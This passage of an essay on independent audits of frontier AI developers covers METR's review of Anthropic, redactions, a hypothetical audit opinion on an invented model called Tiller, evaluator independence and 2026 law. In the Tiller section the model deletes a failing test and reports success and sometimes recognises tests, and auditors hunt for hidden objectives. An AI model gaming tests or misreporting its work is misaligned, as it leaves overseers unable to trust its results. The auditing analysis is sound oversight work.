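The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions about how hard the tasks are, so the wider range is the better guide. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

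METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run, and the results may be uninformative.

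In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors.) This makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its finding. Cotra went further than the research review. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that the assessment and Anthropic's policy together suggest that the company has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Both readings can be correct, because the research review was about the July models and the assessment was about October.

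Anthropic disputed little of this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact size of the speedup was hard to establish.

### What redactions do to the reader

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the acceleration assessment. It told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

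A reader who has only the public benchmark analysis can't tell a 10% speedup from a near tripling. METR narrowed the range with evidence that the public can't see, but much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure which was right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public therefore has almost nothing to test that finding against.

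Redactions can also mislead, because a company doesn't choose what to withhold at random. After seeing examples missing from the public Risk Report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The private wording about the factor of two was also less reassuring than the public wording. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and the company may have had good reasons for each omission. But an auditor who has read everything can warn readers when the full evidence is worse than the published part, without revealing what was withheld.

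Anthropic says it admits evaluators to narrow the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. The November documents suggest that this is working, but that a new gap has opened between the evaluators and everyone else. The terms Anthropic announced in October may help a little. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the company may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But those categories include information about model architecture, which could be read broadly enough to cover a lot of evidence.

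### What the report has to disclose

The report should distinguish what the company refused from what the auditor never asked for. METR did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa explains that METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to try them, but a reader might assume Anthropic refused. Anthropic could decline individual requests. A published list of requests and answers, which Larkfield's agreement requires, would remove doubt about what was refused.

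**Redactions.** METR's reports open with a summary of who could redact what. In its report on four companies' internal agents, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It could not say this about the acceleration assessment, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version, judged the redactions against four criteria, and separated public from non-public evidence so that readers could at least see which conclusions they could check.

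**Dates and versions.** An opinion needs the date of the evidence as well as the date of publication, or readers will apply it to newer models. METR's research review, for example, appeared 113 days after the cut-off date for the models it covered. The company's documents change too. In the sabotage review, METR (2026) assessed versions dated 11 February and 3 March and described how its two reviews differed. Without this record, Anthropic's improved text could have made METR's original criticism look unfounded.

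Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they had made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but had not altered any conclusion. An auditor could go further by publishing the draft conclusions alongside the final ones.

**Dissent.** In a financial audit, the team must settle its differences before the firm signs, and outsiders see one opinion. That works when the team can use detailed standards to decide who is right. METR's team was not unanimous about the acceleration at Anthropic, and no such standard could have settled the matter. When experts who saw the same evidence disagree about it, auditors should report how many dissented, what they would have concluded and why, because this shows the uncertainty better than a hedged sentence that everyone could sign.

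### The opinion on Tiller

For claim (a), the auditor found no failures in 29,956 tests of build 46, the last version Larkfield released in September. A detector recognised 40% of them as tests, so they aren't enough on their own to settle the claim. The auditor so had Larkfield run a program that compared logged file changes with each customer's permissions across 300,000 customer tasks on the same build. It found four violations, all of which the customers could reverse. The program had caught 70% of planted violations. At that detection rate, finding four violations puts the true failure rate below about 1 in 23,000, at 95% confidence. These were real tasks, so Tiller had no test to recognise. The program can miss changes that never reach the log, but the tests would catch those. Together, the tests and the task review justify an unqualified opinion.

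For claim (c), the readers checked 2,000 of the 10,000 internal sessions that had credentials for live services. They found six unpermitted actions missing from the incident register, which suggests about 38 across all 10,000 sessions, though anything from about 15 to 80 is plausible. Even one missing action would disprove the claim. Adding the six to the register now would not change that, because the claim is about what Larkfield recorded and reviewed at the time.

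With the other invented findings filled in, the opinion could read:

> The auditor examined build 46 of Tiller, the records of its training, and Larkfield's internal use of Tiller from 1 April to 30 September 2026. It worked at level AAL-2, assuming that Larkfield did not set out to deceive it. It did not examine the security of the code Tiller writes, criminals' use of Tiller, or the protection of its weights against theft. On claim (a), the auditor gives an **unqualified opinion** that build 46 altered or deleted files without permission in fewer than 1 in 10,000 customer tasks. On 30 November it ran a shorter set of tests on build 61, then in use, and found no change. This opinion lapses for any later build that the auditor has not checked. The auditor gives **no opinion** on claim (b), because no accepted criteria exist for deciding whether a model has a conflicting objective. It searched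 for one and found none, using methods that found six of ten planted objectives. It also found two internal sessions in which Tiller deleted a failing test and reported success, and it could not establish why. The auditor gives a **qualified opinion** that no stage of training rewarded Tiller for an action that its permissions forbade. The opinion is qualified because Larkfield had deleted the scores from one of the seven stages, so the auditor could not check it. Forbidden actions were no more common at the checkpoint after that stage than at the one before. One of the auditor's eight staff dissented and would have disclaimed an opinion on training rewards, because the unchecked stage is the one most likely to have rewarded the deletion of tests. The auditor gives an **adverse opinion** on Larkfield's claim that the search methods would find at least nine of ten planted objectives, because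 they found six. It also gives an **adverse opinion** on claim (c), because Larkfield did not record every unpermitted action. In sessions with live credentials, Larkfield's register probably omits between 15 and 80. Larkfield refused one request, for an interview with a contractor who had worked on the unchecked stage. It also removed two customers' names from this report, neither of which affects a conclusion.

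The auditor gives no overall grade because an average would hide the differences between the claims. A customer who cares about lost files can rely on the opinion on claim (a), for which the auditor has good evidence. An insurer worried about Larkfield's internal use gets an adverse opinion and a figure to support it. The assumption about deceit matters less for claim (c) than it would if the opinion were favourable, since hidden logs could only increase the number of missing actions.

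### Whether companies act on findings

An adverse opinion helps customers directly, because they can stop buying, but it protects everyone else only if Larkfield fixes the problem or someone forces it to.

The best evidence on how developers respond to evaluations comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings in them. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.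 Governments and other policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% covers findings that no company publicly credited with prompting a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A finding that led a developer to quietly retrain its model would still be among the 154, so the 86% is not the share that companies ignored. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, including lawyers' advice and a wish not to advertise a weakness that attackers could still exploit in older versions. The study therefore gives little idea of how often outside findings make models safer. It does show that the public usually can't tell whether a company has acted on a finding, which also benefits companies that fix nothing.

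Outside scrutiny can also work in ways that such a count would miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the fourth of the company's hacking incidents came to light while its staff were gathering transcripts for METR. Preparing for the examination exposed a gap in the company's own review before METR had found anything.

Larkfield's auditor can make the response easier to trace by numbering its findings and printing Larkfield's reply under each one, with a date for the repair. It would print the reply even if Larkfield said only that it "takes the finding seriously". In reply to the finding about missing incidents, Larkfield might promise that by 31 January 2027 it will log every command that uses live credentials in a register its engineers can't edit. The auditor would then draw a new sample of sessions from February and publish whether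 the change had worked.

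## Who selects, pays and inspects the auditor, and what the law requires

Larkfield's auditor has just told a paying client that one of its claims is false. Every auditor that wants the work knows Larkfield can hire a different firm next year.

Suppose the audit earns the firm a profit of $1 million a year and would normally continue for another five years. If an honest adverse opinion makes Larkfield 60 percentage points more likely to leave, it costs the firm 0.6 × $5 million = $3 million on average. A false clean opinion costs the firm money only if somebody discovers it. At a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million ÷ 0.05 = $60 million for honesty to be more profitable. If inspectors rechecked enough audits to raise that chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $6 million would be enough. If Larkfield had no say in who audits it next year, an honest adverse opinion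 would cost the firm almost nothing.

The figures are invented, and few auditors would decide by such a calculation. The pressure more often affects borderline judgements, such as whether a gap in the evidence is material. But the arithmetic suggests two remedies: taking the choice of auditor away from the company, or making it likely that someone will catch a false opinion.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

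The best evidence for both remedies comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. The state regulator licensed the auditors and limited how many years in a row a firm could audit the same plant. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that the system had largely failed anyway. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

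With the regulator's help, the researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The audit system stayed the same for 240 plants. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then back-checked a random sample of plants by repeating the measurements soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

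Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some firms worked under both the old and new rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

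The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The plants also had a reason to clean up, because the reports went to a regulator that could shut them down. Without such a regulator, honest auditing might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

Back-checks work when a second person can repeat the measurement. Another team could rerun a random share of the tests for claim (a), or reread some of the internal sessions behind claim (c). It could not check a judgement about Tiller's hidden objectives this way, because nobody has a reliable measurement to compare it with. Assigning auditors at random is also difficult in AI, because it requires a pool of competent firms, and for some kinds of work on frontier models there may be only two or three.

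### What changed in accounting after Enron

Financial auditing took a different course. Companies still pay their auditors, but the law restricts the relationship. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other services to the same client. Enron went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then set new rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States:

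- **Consulting.** An auditor may not sell the company it audits certain other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial software.
- **Rotation.** The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years, although the company may keep the same firm.
- **Cooling-off.** If someone from the audit team takes a top financial job at the client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year.
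- **Selection.** A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts it examines.
- **Inspection.** The PCAOB, which the Act created, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for it.

Inspecting auditors seems to improve their audits. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors and some in countries that kept them out. The auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat.

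The rules have not ended bad financial audits. In 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Even at the four largest US firms, which have detailed standards, a century of practice and yearly inspections, the figures were 26% and 20%. Inspectors mostly choose audits where they expect trouble, so the share across all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. No one inspects AI evaluators, so no comparable rate is published for them.

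### Who pays the evaluators of AI

Evaluators of AI models have very different funding policies. METR gets most of its funding from donations and has a small contract from the European AI Office. It accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is more permissive, allowing it to take money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, if it discloses this. It had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and a sceptic could as easily worry that it will be too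 harsh on a competitor of its Anthropic donors as that it will be too lenient.

Accenture, the consulting firm that will evaluate Anthropic, has a commercial relationship with the company and the largest deployment of its coding agent, Claude Code. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly but would prefer pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

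Anthropic has since written that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture meets the financial condition if dependence is measured by revenue. Even if it received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people at Faculty who do the work may depend on the contract much more than Accenture, their parent company, does. Accenture also earns money by helping clients deploy AI, and could lose some of that business if it found that Claude was unsafe. Andersen had a similar conflict, since its client paid it more for other services than for the audit.

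An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on the company it evaluates. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it ran under an unpaid agreement. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's report on the model. An accountant who let a client edit the audit opinion would struggle to call it independent, whoever paid for the audit. METR's terms have improved since then.

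Some payers, such as insurers, would want an accurate audit. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI. He said that insurers might require audits before they cover a business that relies on AI (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). An insurer that chose the auditor would lose money on a false clean opinion, so its interests would match those of Larkfield's customers quite well. It would care less about harm to people who can't claim on the policy. AVERI has a funding tie to the insurance industry, since its donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer that writes standards for auditors to check.

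Pooled funding could copy the PCAOB's levy. Each developer would pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue or computing use, and an independent board would choose the evaluators. That way, no company could withhold money from an evaluator it disliked. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

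### Staff who move between evaluators and companies

People can have conflicts of interest even when their employer has none. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' operating conditions, requires evaluators to disclose whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. This question is too narrow, as Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, because it misses someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. During METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer on the checklist was still "No", which was accurate. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this case, so METR may disclose more than the standard requires.

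Scientific journals ask for more; PNAS, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before submission. If AI evaluators used that rule to ban people instead of requiring disclosure, many of those who understand frontier training would have to wait four years before working on an evaluation. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a more workable rule for their medical guideline panels. Members with ties to a company or its competitor may discuss the recommendations those ties affect but may not vote on them. An AI auditor could likewise let a former Larkfield engineer explain the training software but not help decide the audit opinion.

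Ties to competitors also matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But Bak-Coleman points out that the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues more broadly that the same wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel if oil or tobacco companies had evaluators with such backing. He also cites research on drug trials, where the link between funding and findings has been measured. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network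 that assesses medical evidence, found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. Direct sponsorship of this kind is a stronger tie than a donation made through a charity by someone who also owns AI shares, and nobody has measured how such donations affect AI evaluations.

The field is so small that almost any group of experts has such ties. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how California should implement its AI law. It discloses that one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the state agency that receives AI companies' incident reports.

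### Whether METR can check Anthropic

The strongest criticism of current practice came in September, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a possible embedded evaluator and cited bank supervision as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues on four grounds that it is not.

**Social ties.** METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a man who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined the board after the investigation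 ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluate models.

Because of the timing, the objection doesn't apply to that investigation, but it does apply to later work. US rules disqualify an accountant from an audit if the accountant's spouse sits on the client's board. METR is now assessing OpenAI again, and it could resolve the objection by stating who has stepped aside. The point about expertise explains why ties are common, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

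METR refuses cash from AI companies but takes tokens, which Gyges says are worth millions of dollars. METR can't spend tokens on salaries, so they are less of a temptation than a fee, but it would have to cut back its research if a company withdrew them. Gyges also reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits there is no proof.

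METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so a team of METR's size could not watch everything Anthropic does. Auditors never watch everything, and Larkfield's auditor learned a good deal about 10,000 internal sessions by reading 2,000. Small size is a bigger problem when the audit covers a company's whole conduct instead of one question. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, similarly says that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions.

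Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner, and the examiner's agency can impose penalties. Gyges ranks this objection, that METR lacks authority, last, but it is the hardest to answer. Dismissing METR would embarrass Anthropic, but that deters it only while the public, customers and governments are watching.

METR's best defence against the suspicion of capture is its published criticism of Anthropic, which a captured evaluator would probably have softened. In its review of the February report, METR found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate, and in October Jurkovic and colleagues criticised the company's case on misalignment just as bluntly. But in both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR's conclusion would stop a release. Outsiders also cannot repeat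 the work that relies on evidence METR had to withhold, whereas in Gujarat repeat measurements allowed researchers to tell honest auditors from dishonest ones.

Gyges is right that METR is not a regulator, and comparing it to bank examiners overstates its role. METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, but it can still usefully inform the public about what it sees. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which would be practical and cost little.

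Embedding evaluators in a company puts their independence at risk even if they had no earlier ties to it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Accounting firms address this risk by rotating auditors. An embedded team could similarly change its lead every year and have a colleague who has never worked at the company review the draft, though each handover would lose some knowledge of systems that take months to learn.

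### Too few auditors, and how to license them

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. People who understand these roles are scarce, and Kahn notes that the companies under audit often hire them away with lucrative offers.

METR's assessment of research acceleration used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or roughly half a person-year, to study one question at one company. If evaluators studied one question of that size in each of the four categories of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover, and did so twice a year at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, they would need about 25 person-years annually. That is most of METR's workforce, and the work would still fall well short of a full audit.

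Brundage proposes building mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety non-profits and universities. This would help most with work that specialists can do separately. For example, an accountant can test whether a release gate worked all year, while an AI researcher searches the model's activations. It would help less with judgements that need both kinds of knowledge, such as whether a reviewer was right to dismiss an alert.

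Governments and auditors' organisations also want a way to tell who is qualified. Desai (2026) objects in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, independent review of auditors' quality, and accreditation where appropriate. Stricter entry rules would favour her own assurance firm over newer competitors, but the gap she describes is real. Under the accord, a company could hire a firm to assess controls that the firm had helped to design.

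Three states have begun to legislate on third-party AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group advised legislators on some of the measures and supports them. Under California's SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits.

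Licensing alone is a weak safeguard. The auditors in Gujarat had licences, and most of the particulate violations still went unreported. Licensing can also do harm if the test covers only paperwork, because it would keep out skilled researchers and admit firms that are good at paperwork. A better test would resemble the checks on medical laboratories, which receive samples whose contents the assessor already knows. A licensing body could give each applicant a set of models, some with planted faults, and publish how many faults the applicant found and how many false alarms it raised. Scores might be low at first, since a capable team with 160 hours classified only one model in five correctly in the sandbagging game.

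The shortage of qualified firms also makes independence harder. A regulator that wants to assign auditors by lottery, exclude firms with recent ties to the company and rotate auditors regularly would have to relax at least one of these rules. The lottery should probably be the last one it relaxes, because it removes the company's power to reward a lenient auditor, but it works only if every firm in the pool can do the audit.

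### What the law requires in December 2026

Illinois has the most direct mandate. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. It also regulates the auditor's access and how the results are kept and published. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it each year. If the auditor checks a developer against the developer's own framework, a developer with a vague framework is unlikely to fail. Illinois will therefore need to enforce the content of the frameworks as well as the audits.

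The other main rules either stop short of requiring an audit of AI developers or apply to other businesses:

| Rule | Trigger | Who examines | What they examine | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations of training | The developer; under the Code, usually also a qualified outside evaluator | The model's systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
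| California SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | No outside auditor required | The developer publishes its own framework and risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | A company's voluntary signature | An outside auditor or evaluator the company hires | Whether the company's safety controls work | None |
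| EU Digital Services Act | An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An independent firm the company chooses and pays | The company's duties under the Act, every year | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An employer's use of an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces decisions on hiring or promotion | An independent auditor | Differences in outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity, every year | $1,500 per violation |

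The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early enough and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The shortage of auditors can therefore exempt a company from outside evaluation. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine these developers.

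Kahn reports that some people read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors. The Act lets providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, although Kahn writes that it requires an external "conformity assessment" for such uses, which include deciding who gets a loan.

**California's SB 53** has applied since January 2026. Singer and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify", because companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies gain the means to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A large developer must still disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, even if none did. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a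 stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord in September. They agreed that by 31 December they would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan reports that by 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

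The auditor will therefore start a month before the company must have the standards that the auditor might test. Financial auditors would want the criteria settled before the work begins. An early start could still be useful if the auditor comments on draft standards, but a firm that helps write them shouldn't later judge compliance. No one can fine a company that misses a deadline.

**Bills in Congress.** Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government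 evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It comes closest to the bank supervision that Amodei cited, because a company could not choose or dismiss a government evaluator. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

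### How two earlier audit mandates worked

New York City's law on hiring tools, which took effect in 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor compare how often a tool selects or favours people of different sexes and races, and to publish a summary. Such a mandate can easily fail because the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a very unequal result and keep using the tool.

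In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers in the city. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. An outsider can't tell from a missing report whether any of the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" a decision because a manager also looks at the applications.

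Enforcement didn't make up for this. The city department in charge relied largely on complaints and received only two about the tools in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little basis for complaining. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

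Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They found that auditors had trouble getting data and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. California's register of AI auditors could help with the disagreement over legitimacy, but neither a register nor a licence gives auditors access to data.

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids several of these faults. The Commission publishes a list of the services the law covers, starting with 19 in April 2023, so anyone can see which services must be audited. The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Auditors must aim for reasonable assurance and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A negative conclusion on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a company can't offset a failure with good results on other duties.

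The independence rules resemble those for accountants. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Fees can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has the incentive to report favourably that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat.

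The Commission can act on its own evidence without waiting for an audit. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, and fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and for failures in its advertising archive and in researchers' access to data. Little can be concluded from this case about whether the audits improved anyone's conduct. The yearly reports can still give the Commission leads, but a favourable audit doesn't protect a platform from investigation.

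Illinois could copy the simplest part of the European system by publishing a list of the developers that must be audited each year. Anyone could then tell on the due date if a report was missing.
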